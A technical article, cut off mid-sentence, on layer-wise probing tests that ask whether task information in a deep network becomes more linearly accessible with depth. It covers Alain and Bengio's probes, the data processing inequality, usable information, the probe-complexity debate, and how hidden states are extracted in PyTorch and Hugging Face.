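# Layer-wise monotonicity tests: does task information in a deep network increase toward the output?

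## The claim that deeper layers know more, and where it came from

A layer-wise monotonicity test measures how well a simple classifier can solve a task using only the output of each layer in a trained neural network, and checks whether the score rises steadily from the first layer to the last. A deep network turns raw input into an answer through many small steps, so one would expect each step to make the answer a little easier to extract. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, reported that this holds almost without exception in the image classifiers they examined.

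### Layers and representations

A deep network is a chain of functions. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark for comparing the insides of networks, write a network with L layers as

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1,

which means that the first layer acts on the input, the second acts on whatever the first produced, and so on to the end. Stop the computation after layer l and the result is a vector of numbers, the layer's representation of that input. Run N inputs through the network, stack the N vectors as rows, and the representation becomes a matrix with N rows. Its number of columns is the width of the layer, which may change from one layer to the next.

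In a classification task, every example has a label that gives the correct answer, such as the digit in a handwritten image or the kind of animal in a photograph. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its final output assigns high probability to the correct labels. It usually does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. A large network can memorise its training examples, so researchers evaluate it on a held-out set of labelled examples that were not used to fit the weights. Validation and test sets are both held-out sets, but researchers may consult the validation set while they are still making choices about the model.

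Most current language models are transformers, and their layers have a particular structure. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out for models that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The embedding layer comes first. It looks up a vector for each token in a table, and that vector depends on the token alone, whatever the rest of the sentence may be. Then come the transformer blocks, each with two parts. Attention computes a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the block adds that result too. Leaving out some rescaling steps, for position i and block l:

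x_mid = x_i(l−1) + Attention(x_1(l−1), …, x_i(l−1))

x_i(l) = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The running vector x_i is the residual stream. By convention, x_i(0), or "layer 0", is the embedding, and the vector after the last block is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added. The width stays the same throughout, which makes transformer layers easier to compare with one another than the layers of most image networks. However, addition does not guarantee that earlier information is preserved, because all blocks add to the same fixed set of coordinates, and a late block can cancel or swamp what an early one added.

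### The linear probe and the layer curve

To score a layer, one needs a way of solving the task from its representation. The usual device is a probing classifier, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's representations. Alain and Bengio used the plainest version, a linear one. If h_k is the representation at layer k and there are D possible labels, the probe computes

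f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b).

Here W is a matrix of weights with one row per label, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the D resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The experimenter fits W and b separately for each layer by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples. The network's own weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same system.

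A linear probe computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, so it does well only where flat boundaries can separate the classes. Its performance therefore measures linear separability, and a layer can do poorly even if it holds all the relevant information, in a form that flat boundaries can't separate. Fitting a linear classifier with softmax and cross-entropy is also a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. If the experimenter has enough data and runs the fit to the end, differences in performance between two layers come from differences in their representations. Fitting a probe with hidden layers of its own would not be a convex problem, which is why Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use one.

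A layer curve plots the probe's score against depth. The curve is monotone if it never falls from one layer to the next, and strictly monotone if it always rises. Many papers plot error instead of accuracy, in which case a monotone improvement appears as a curve that never rises.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) tests whether a language model's internal state contains an estimate of how much longer its answer will run. The model is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight transformer, and the task is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At each layer, a separate linear probe predicts the number of tokens still to come. The probes' average error is high in the early layers, falls through the middle third of the network and levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. A curve with a plateau like that could pass a test for monotonicity but not for strict monotonicity. The baseline is layer 0,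 the embedding. The probe there does far worse than a probe that uses all layers at once, so the remaining length can't be read from the current token alone.

### Another test of the same name

"Layer monotonicity" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first because both involve one matrix per layer of a trained network. The *ReSi* benchmark uses the phrase for the expectation that layers grow less alike as the distance between them increases. For example, layer 3 should resemble layer 4 more than it resembles layer 9, because fewer transformations lie between them. Checking this requires no labels, only a similarity measure, which is a function that takes two representation matrices and returns one number for how alike they are.

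The two kinds of test also evaluate different things. Klabunde and colleagues assume that the ordering by distance is correct and use it to grade 24 similarity measures. If a measure gets the ordering wrong, they count that against the measure, not the network. They note that skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, could break the assumption, and they controlled for them. A test of task scores instead checks whether the scores rise with depth at all.

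Neither property implies the other. If each layer of a network added a little random noise to the output of the one before, the layers would drift steadily apart, as the similarity test requires, but every probe score would get worse with depth.

### Earlier evidence for the rise

Montavon, Braun and Müller looked for a layer-by-layer improvement before Alain and Bengio did. Their 2011 paper, *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, stated the formal hypothesis that as an input passes through more layers, "simpler and more accurate representations of the learning problem are obtained". Their method was more elaborate than a linear probe. For each layer, they computed the similarity of every pair of examples with a Gaussian kernel, a function that is close to one for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. From this table of similarities they extracted the d leading components, the directions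 that account for most of the variation, and fitted a linear model using only those components. This gave an error e(d) for each d. A smaller d means a simpler model, so the curve of e(d) shows how accuracy trades off against simplicity at that layer.

By this definition, a deeper layer is unambiguously better only if its error is lower at every d. Montavon and colleagues also described a mixed case, in which a layer concentrates the label information into the first few components but loses some of it. The deeper layer then gives lower error for simple models and higher error for complex ones. A single probe score per layer cannot show this difference. They found that deep networks build increasingly good representations layer after layer, though Alain and Bengio point out that the evidence came from convolutional networks of limited depth and a subset of 10,000 training images.

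Two years later, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) included what amounts to a layer curve for a much larger network, trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The experimenters cut the network off after different layers and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) on top, using two other image collections. On Caltech-256, accuracy rose from 24.6% at layer 1 to 39.6%, 46.0%, 51.3% and 65.6% at layers 2 to 5, and reached 71.7% at layer 7. On Caltech-101, it rose from 44.8% at layer 1 to 86.2% at layer 5, then fell slightly to 85.5% at layer 7.

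The paper calls this a steady improvement, which is fair overall. The drop on Caltech-101 is within the stated margins of error, and with a softmax classifier, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.4% between the same two layers. So already in 2013, whether accuracy rose or fell at the last step depended on the choice of linear classifier.

### Alain and Bengio's experiments

The 2016 study focused on the curve itself. It first appeared as a preprint, and ICLR, an annual machine-learning conference, listed it among its 2017 workshop posters. The experiments cover three convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and deeper layers typically have smaller grids and more channels.

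The smallest of the three networks classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. It had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after each convolution, activation function and pooling step (which condenses neighbouring values into one). They ran the probes before training and again at the end.

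In the untrained network, whose weights were random, probe error on held-out digits still fell from 8% to 2% with depth. Most of the drop came at the first ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. Earlier work on random projections had already found that random nonlinear features can make classes easier to separate with a flat boundary. A falling error curve alone therefore does not show that the network has learned anything, and it is more useful to compare the curve with that of the same architecture before training. After training, error fell at each successive probe except at the first fully connected layer, just before its activation function, where Alain and Bengio report a "minor kink".

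Inception v3, the second network, classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Some of its layers produce hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, too many for a practical probe, so each probe used a fixed random selection of 1,000. The authors admit that this favours the narrower layers, because 1,000 numbers are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320. After about two weeks of training, the probes' error fell smoothly with depth. The authors show this in a diagram of the network that colours each layer by its error, so readers can see the trend but cannot check it for small reversals.

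The published numbers are for ResNet-50, which was also trained on ImageNet. It has 16 residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, much as a transformer block does. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel's grid into a single number, so each probe had one input per channel. The validation errors were as follows:

| Position in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe validation error, in order of depth |
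|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

With 1,000 categories, blind guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the probe on the input image did barely better than chance. From there to the last block, the error fell at 15 of 16 steps, rising only between blocks 7 and 8, from 0.76 to 0.77. At that point the grid shrinks from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14 and the number of channels doubles. The deeper probes thus had more inputs as well as more processing before them, and the raw curve mixes the two effects. Most of the improvement came in the last eight blocks, which cut the error from 0.77 to 0.31, while the first eight cut it from 0.99 to 0.77.

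### The wording of the claim, and why it was a surprise

The paper's abstract says that linear separability is observed to "increase monotonically along the depth of the model". The captions and discussion use the weaker phrase "almost perfectly monotonic". The weaker wording fits the ResNet-50 numbers and the MNIST network's curve, which has a kink, because neither curve is monotonic under a strict definition.

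Alain and Bengio were struck that nothing in the training procedure directly requires this pattern. The final stage of an image classifier has the same form as a probe, a linear map followed by softmax. Cross-entropy training therefore strongly pushes the last representation to be linearly separable, but it sets no such target for the intermediate layers. A network could in principle make the classes separable only in the last two or three layers and achieve the same loss. In their account, any separability in the middle arises only as a by-product. The result also seemed odd because, by the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it.

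They took the regularity as a hint that the representations have a "greedy" aspect, as if each layer improved the answer as much as it could instead of preparing for later layers. They offered no mechanism and asked for a deeper investigation. The result is somewhat less surprising for Inception v3 than for the other two networks, because Inception v3 has an auxiliary branch, a second classifier attached partway along the network that contributes to training. Some of its intermediate layers were therefore trained directly to be useful for classification.

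The paper's conclusion drops the "almost" and refers to deeper layers in general. Its evidence comes from only three convolutional networks, with probes that predicted the same labels the networks had trained on. It proposed testing recurrent networks and other image classifiers next. In transformers, and with tasks that differ from the training objective, the pattern often does not hold. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fitted logistic-regression probes to every layer of seven language models with different attention mechanisms, to see where information needed for retrieval becomes readable. Accuracy typically peaked in the intermediate layers and declined after them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that a linear projection best identifies the task a transformer is performing when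 applied to the middle layers. That paper suggests the later layers probably still contain this information, re-encoded in a form suited to predicting the next token.

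## Why information cannot grow with depth but its accessibility can

Alain and Bengio found their rising curves odd because of the data processing inequality, a theorem about Shannon information (also called mutual information). Let Y be the label and R the representation at some layer. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about the label before seeing anything, and H(Y | R) measures how uncertain the observer remains, on average, after seeing R. The Shannon information is the difference:

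I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

This definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so it ignores how hard the information is to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the same image, which is its raw data written out as digits. The hex dump contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone deciding whether to run.

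### The inequality and its proof

Suppose a network computes B from A alone, perhaps adding noise that has nothing to do with Y. Then B can add nothing about Y for an observer who already has A, so I(Y; B | A) = 0. The chain rule of information theory splits the information in the pair (A, B) in two ways:

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B)

The second term of the first split is zero, and information is never negative, so

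I(Y; A) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B) ≥ I(Y; B).

The two sides are equal when B keeps everything in A that bears on Y. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else, so the argument applies at every step. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review of attempts to measure these quantities, writes out the result for layers R_1 to R_m:

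I(Y; R_1) ≥ I(Y; R_2) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; R_m)

This holds for any weights, trained or random. An accurate classifier's output must have a lot of information about the label, so every earlier layer must have at least as much. With ten equally common classes, the label has 3.3 bits of entropy, and a classifier that is right 97% of the time must have at least 3.0 bits of information about it at every layer. So in a good classifier, Shannon information about the label starts near its maximum and falls only slightly with depth.

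### The condition that is often missed

The proof requires B to depend only on A, so it applies to a layer's whole state, meaning everything the rest of the network receives. Many layer curves plot results for only part of that state.

Analyses of transformers usually examine the vector at one token's position, which is only part of the layer's full state. Attention mixes in the vectors at other positions, so this vector's Shannon information about a label can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose the label is whether a prompt's first token is "yes", and the last token is always a question mark. The last position's vector has no information about the label at layer 0. If attention in the first block copies the first token's identity to the last position, the vector there then has all the information about the label, but the information in the full state has not increased.

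*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a linguistic example. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love", and a vector that depends on the word alone cannot distinguish the two uses. The paper compares fastText, a fixed table of word vectors, with the output of BERT, a transformer that processes a whole sentence at once. The task is to predict the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. In English, this relation has an entropy of 4.48 bits. A probe left about 1.00 bit of uncertainty when given the fastText vectors and 0.45 bits when given BERT's. For parts of speech, which depend less on context, the figures were 0.39 and 0.23 out of 3.61 bits.

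Skip connections also break the chain. In a residual network, the next block receives x + f(x), the old state plus the block's correction. This sum belongs to the chain, but f(x) alone does not, because x bypasses it. If f(x) were zero for every input, a probe on f(x) would recover nothing, while a probe on the sum would recover everything that was in x. The same applies to attention and feed-forward outputs taken before the network adds them to the residual stream.

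Averaging has a similar effect. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of ResNet-50 to a single number before probing it, but the network itself passes the full grid to the next block. The inequality therefore does not prevent the Shannon information in the pooled vectors behind their published curve from increasing from one block to the next.

### Why nobody plots Shannon information instead

The obvious response would be to measure I(Y; R) at every layer and see how fast it falls. Researchers tried something similar in the dispute over the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a good layer keeps the input's information about the label and discards the rest. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a small network first gained information about the label during training and then slowly lost information about the input. They attributed the network's ability to generalise to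 the second phase.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and found that the second phase depended on the activation function. The original network used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. To get a finite estimate of the information, the original experimenters had sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins. As the weights grow, tanh pushes most outputs into the two end bins, and the estimate drops towards one bit per unit. When Saxe and colleagues switched to ReLU, which has no upper limit, the estimated information about the input only rose during training. They point out that the true value is generally infinite in both cases unless the network adds noise.

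*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise for deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. If the input is continuous, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite. If the input comes from a finite list, the mutual information equals the input's entropy at every layer and for almost any weights, because different inputs land on different points, however close together. The original experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was 12 bits throughout training, and the binned estimates converge to 12 bits as the bins shrink. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the estimates with larger bins had measured how tightly the network clusters inputs of the same class. In their own networks, which had added noise to make the information finite, the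 clusters also became tighter from layer to layer. This change in geometry is much closer than mutual information to what a linear probe detects.

Information about the label, I(Y; R), is at least finite, because a label with finitely many values has finite entropy. But if a network gives every distinct input in a finite dataset a distinct representation at each layer, I(Y; R) equals I(Y; X) throughout, and the curve is flat. Estimates of I(Y; R) can also be badly wrong. Geiger cites a network that classified handwritten digits with 96.93% accuracy while the estimate for its last layer was about 1, although accuracy that high requires about three bits.

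Estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, because binned layers no longer form a Markov chain even when the layers themselves do. In one network that Geiger discusses, the estimated information about the input was higher in the fourth hidden layer than in the third throughout training. The third layer had two units and the fourth had twelve, so the fourth had many more possible combinations of bins.

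Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, had more success with VGG16, a much larger image classifier without skip connections. They used a kernel-based estimator, and its estimates satisfied the inequality at all but one layer, according to the summary by Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Because the inequality is a theorem, the exception must be an estimation error, so the result tests the estimator more than the network. *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* reports that estimates from a related estimator had satisfied the inequality on a small network but not on VGG16.

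### Language models keep the whole prompt

For language models there is now a theorem that settles the shape of the curve. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position of the last layer. The theorem has several conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
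- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. GELU and tanh qualify, while ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- Its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, on the full data or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving them the same vector. Training preserves this result because a step of gradient descent can't map a region that has volume into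 a set that has none. Someone could still make the vectors equal by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

They also searched trained models for collisions, which they defined as two vectors less than 10⁻⁶ apart. Among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, they found none at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. Storing the weights at four bits of precision created no collisions either. They also recovered prompts from the vectors at a single layer, by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the observed vector. For GPT-2 Small, this reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

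If the last position's vector in the last layer identifies the prompt, so does the whole state of every earlier layer, because the network computed that vector from that state. The Shannon information about any property of the prompt is therefore the same in every layer's whole state, from the embedding to the output. So when a probe on a whole layer does badly, it isn't because the information is missing, as Nikolaou and colleagues also note. The last position's vector does gain information, since it starts with information about one token and ends with information about all of them.

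Nikolaou and colleagues use "invertible" in their title in a limited sense. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because normalisation, attention and the linear maps can each send different vectors to the same output. They are invertible only on inputs that correspond to real text. Nikolaou and colleagues agree about the components, and their theorem concerns prompts, not arbitrary vectors. They leave image transformers as an open problem.

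Convolutional networks seem to discard a good deal of information in practice. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from that layer's output in nine image classifiers. Among layers with filters larger than one pixel, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly all at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last in seven of the nine networks. The fall had less to do with depth itself than with how much a layer compresses its input into fewer numbers. The share of variance recovered also reflects what a linear decoder can reconstruct, which is different from Shannon information.

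### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined that quantity by limiting the observer. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes a representation R and returns a probability for every label, written f[R]. It can also receive no input, written ∅, in which case it can only guess from how common the labels are. Then

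H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](Y) that any f in V can reach,

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any f in V can reach,

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R).

The last line is the usable information, or V-information, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Xu and colleagues require that any predictor in V can be swapped for one that makes the same guess for every input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the target. Many familiar probe scores therefore already measure usable information.

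Unlike Shannon information, usable information can rise when a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as an example. A message and its encrypted version have the same Shannon information about any label, because unlimited computation could break the code. But a language classifier will get almost nothing from the encrypted text and a lot from the decrypted text. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, make the same point with a translation model that receives encrypted English input.

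Let t be the processing step applied to R. Predicting from t(R) with a function f is the same as predicting from R with the combined function "first t, then f". An unlimited observer could already use that combined function on R, so t can't improve its predictions. A limited observer may not have the combined function, in which case t does the part of the computation the observer is missing.

An affine step, meaning a linear map plus a constant, can never increase the information usable by a linear probe, because an affine step followed by a linear probe is just another linear probe. Any true rise in a whole layer's linear usable information has to come from the nonlinear parts of the network, such as activation functions, max pooling, or attention. This fits the large gain at the first ReLU in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, and the kink just after an affine map in the trained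 one. However, the trained network's measured error also fell across the convolutions, which are affine. This may be because probes learn from finite data, and one set of coordinates can be easier to learn from than another even if the best possible linear probe is equally good on both.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information. Xu and colleagues prove that for a family of predictors with limited complexity, the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For linear regression with bounded weights and inputs, their bound depends on the layer's width only through the norms of the vectors. No comparable guarantee exists for Shannon information between high-dimensional variables.

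### A worked example: XOR

The smallest case in which processing helps a linear probe is XOR, or "exclusive or". Take two independent fair coin flips, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and let the label y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A hidden layer with two ReLU units computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
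| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The inputs determine the label, which has one bit of entropy, so they contain one bit of Shannon information about it. A linear probe can use none of it. The probe computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability that y is 1. The two inputs with y = 0 have scores b and w₁ + w₂ + b, and the two with y = 1 have scores w₁ + b and w₂ + b. Both pairs have the same average. Cross-entropy is convex in the score, so replacing the scores in each pair with their average never raises the loss. All four inputs then have the same score, and because the labels are evenly split, the best single prediction is a probability of one half. This gives a loss of one bit, the same as with no input, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

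After the hidden layer, y = h₁ − 2h₂. A probe with the score c(h₁ − 2h₂ − ½) classifies every input correctly, and its loss approaches zero as c grows. The usable information is now 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If a second layer passes on h₁ and drops h₂, an observer can still work out the label, since y is 1 exactly when h₁ is 1. But this value of h₁ lies between the two values where y = 0, so by the same averaging argument a linear probe scores zero again.

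| Quantity | Inputs | Hidden layer | h₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon information about the inputs | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Shannon information about the label | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information usable by a linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy of any linear classifier | 75% | 100% | 75% |

The hidden layer is the best layer for the probe, even though it loses half a bit of information about the inputs by merging (0, 1) with (1, 0). The third column is just as important for interpreting layer curves, because it shows that usable information can fall to zero while Shannon information about the label does not change.

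The last row shows that accuracy and cross-entropy can give conflicting results for the same layer. A linear rule that answers 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 gets three of the four inputs right, even though no linear probe can lower the cross-entropy. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) prove in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that accuracy only loosely bounds a probe's information estimate, and recommend using the cross-entropy.

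### What a probe's loss measures

A probe's cross-entropy has a direct link to Shannon information. Let p(y | R) be the true probability of each label given the representation, and q(y | R) the probe's estimate. Pimentel and colleagues split the probe's average loss into two parts:

cross-entropy of q = H(Y | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

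H(Y) − cross-entropy of q = I(Y; R) − average KL(p ‖ q) ≤ I(Y; R).

The label's entropy minus the probe's loss, measured on held-out data, is a lower bound on the Shannon information that a representation contains about the label. For English parts of speech, the entropy is 3.61 bits and the probe's loss on BERT's vectors is 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits about the part of speech.

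For the best possible linear probe, the left-hand side is exactly the usable information for linear predictors. The layer curve is then the Shannon information minus a gap, which is the information that linear probes miss. Shannon information for the whole state can't rise with depth, so if the curve rises, the gap must be shrinking faster than information is being lost. Choi and colleagues use this argument to explain curves that peak in the middle of a network. In their account, the label becomes easier to separate up to the peak, and after it the curve falls because information or separability is lost.

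One test of this idea used XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers, to classify spoken words and speech sounds. It compared linear probes with larger probes that included all the remaining layers of the network, which were fine-tuned. The linear probes for words peaked in the middle layers. The larger probes gave higher estimates of task information throughout, and these dropped steeply only near the end, where few layers remained to fine-tune and the large probe became almost linear. Much of the rise in the linear curve therefore came from information that earlier layers already held in nonlinear form.

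Choi and colleagues also propose a measure of how good a representation is, based on the margin d between two perfectly separable, equally common classes. The error of a linear probe's information estimate is then below e^(−d). But d is in units of the probe's score, so doubling the probe's weights doubles d. The theorem can therefore distinguish between separable layers only if something limits the size of the weights.

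### The dispute over weak and strong probes

If a probe's loss gives a lower bound on information, a stronger probe gives a tighter one. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded, against the usual advice, that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had warned in 2019 that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, so that its success reveals little about the representation. They proposed a control task that gives every word a random label, which a probe can only learn by memorising. In their view, a good probe is selective, meaning it does much better on the real task than on the control.

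Pimentel and colleagues objected that this criterion rewards probes for memorising poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also rejected the underlying distinction between learning a task from a representation and finding the task's structure in it, arguing that the two are the same in terms of Shannon information.

One disputed example compared layers of ELMo, an older language model that Hewitt and Liang had probed for parts of speech. A linear probe did better on the second layer than on layer 0, which represents each word without context. A small neural network probe showed no such advantage. Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to prefer the selective linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the linear result shows only that the information is more accessible in the second layer, and that the misleading network probe should be replaced with a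 more powerful one.

They accept that, if every sentence gets a unique set of vectors, a perfect probe will find exactly as much information in the vectors as in the sentence, and so will measure a fact about language and nothing about the network. They assumed this uniqueness for BERT, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar result for decoder-only models. Their own probes were far from perfect, even though they trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best. On parts of speech, BERT's vectors appeared to have less information than plain fastText vectors in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. This is impossible in theory if BERT's vectors are unique to each sentence. They blamed the limited training data and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", naming Xu and colleagues' usable information as a candidate.

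*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommended choosing probes with a control instead of by cross-entropy alone. It also argued that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to randomising the representations, so the two camps' controls are more similar than they appear. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) still lists limiting the probe and estimating the information as separate remedies, alongside methods that compare a probe with a baseline.

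For a layer-wise monotonicity test, the case for a limited probe is stronger. In the XOR network, a probe with two hidden units would score one bit at all three stages. That flat curve is correct for Shannon information, but the data processing inequality had already ruled out a rise. The linear probe scores 0, 1 and 0 bits, which shows that the network makes the information linearly accessible at the second stage but not at the third. This result holds only for the chosen probe family, and scores from a different family could peak at a different layer.

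Researchers can check how much their results depend on the choice of probe by repeating the measurement with probes of several sizes. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained layers with random ones using decoders that ranged from linear to a wide neural network. The larger decoders often recovered more, but in 18 of 20 cases the linear decoder and the widest one gave the same ranking of the trained and random layers.

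## Extracting a representation from each layer

A probe needs one vector per input from each layer, but a transformer block computes many intermediate arrays, most of them with a vector for every token. The experimenter therefore has to choose which array to save and how to reduce it to one vector. These choices can change the shape of a layer curve, and one common choice makes the curve start at chance regardless of what the network has learned.

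### Hooks and feature extractors

PyTorch, the library used for most of this research, builds a network out of nested modules, such as a block that contains an attention module. The experimenter can attach a function called a forward hook to a module. PyTorch passes the module's output to the hook each time the module finishes, and the hook can save a copy. Hooks can only capture values that some module returns. In many transformers, the block adds attention's output to the residual stream with plain arithmetic, so a hook on the attention module captures that output but not the sum.

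Module names can also be misleading. In Whisper, a speech recogniser, each encoder block has a module called final_layer_norm, which acts before the feed-forward network. A hook there returns a normalised vector from the middle of the block.

The create_feature_extractor function in Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, can extract the output of single operations as well as modules. According to PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection*, the function traces the model to get a graph of its operations, turns the nodes the user has chosen into outputs, and removes everything downstream of them. The nodes have names like "layer4.2.add", the addition at the end of one ResNet-50 block. If the user shortens a name, PyTorch takes the last node that matches, so "layer4" means "layer4.2.relu_2", the activation function after that addition.

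The shorthand can lead someone repeating Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 experiment to probe different points than they did. In torchvision, a "layer" of this network is a group of three to six blocks, so "layer1" to "layer4" give four points where Alain and Bengio had sixteen. Their table labels its rows add_1 to add_16, which suggests that they probed the sums before the activation function, one operation earlier than the point the shorthand refers to.

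The image-model library timm has a features_only option that returns one feature map per resolution level. Its forward_intermediates method returns the outputs of individual vision transformer blocks and can normalise them.

For language models, most researchers use Hugging Face's Transformers library and set output_hidden_states=True. The library now collects the hidden states with its own forward hooks. Cyrilvallez (2026), a developer of the library, made this change in *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* because the previous mechanism temporarily replaced parts of the model during each run, so the collected outputs could be wrong if two threads ran the model at once. The developers added the fix to version 5 in February 2026 but did not backport it to version 4 at the time.

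The new hooks record outputs only from the exact classes listed for each model, as Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains. If a user substitutes another class, such as a compressed version of a layer, and doesn't update the list, the hook never runs. Another fault in version 5 dropped the hidden states from the output of CLIP, an image and text model, until *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* restored them. The record of an experiment should therefore include the library version.

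### How the layers are numbered

Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes hidden_states as a tuple with one entry for the embedding output, if the model has an embedding layer, plus one for each layer's output. A model with an embedding layer and L blocks therefore returns L + 1 entries, with the embedding output as entry 0. In the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2*, a user gets 33 entries from a Llama 2 model with 32 blocks. The thread began because someone had used the library's ready-made pipeline, which returned scores for every word in the vocabulary instead of hidden states.

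Papers number layers differently. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) measures vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, and uses "layer 0" for the embedding and "layer 28" for the last block. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) drops the embedding and counts blocks from 0, so the last of 28 blocks is "layer 27", and its "layer j" corresponds to "layer j + 1" in the first paper. A reader who compares the two without converting will be off by one block.

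### Before or after normalisation

Transformers keep their vectors at a manageable scale with normalisation steps. Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector x by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight g:

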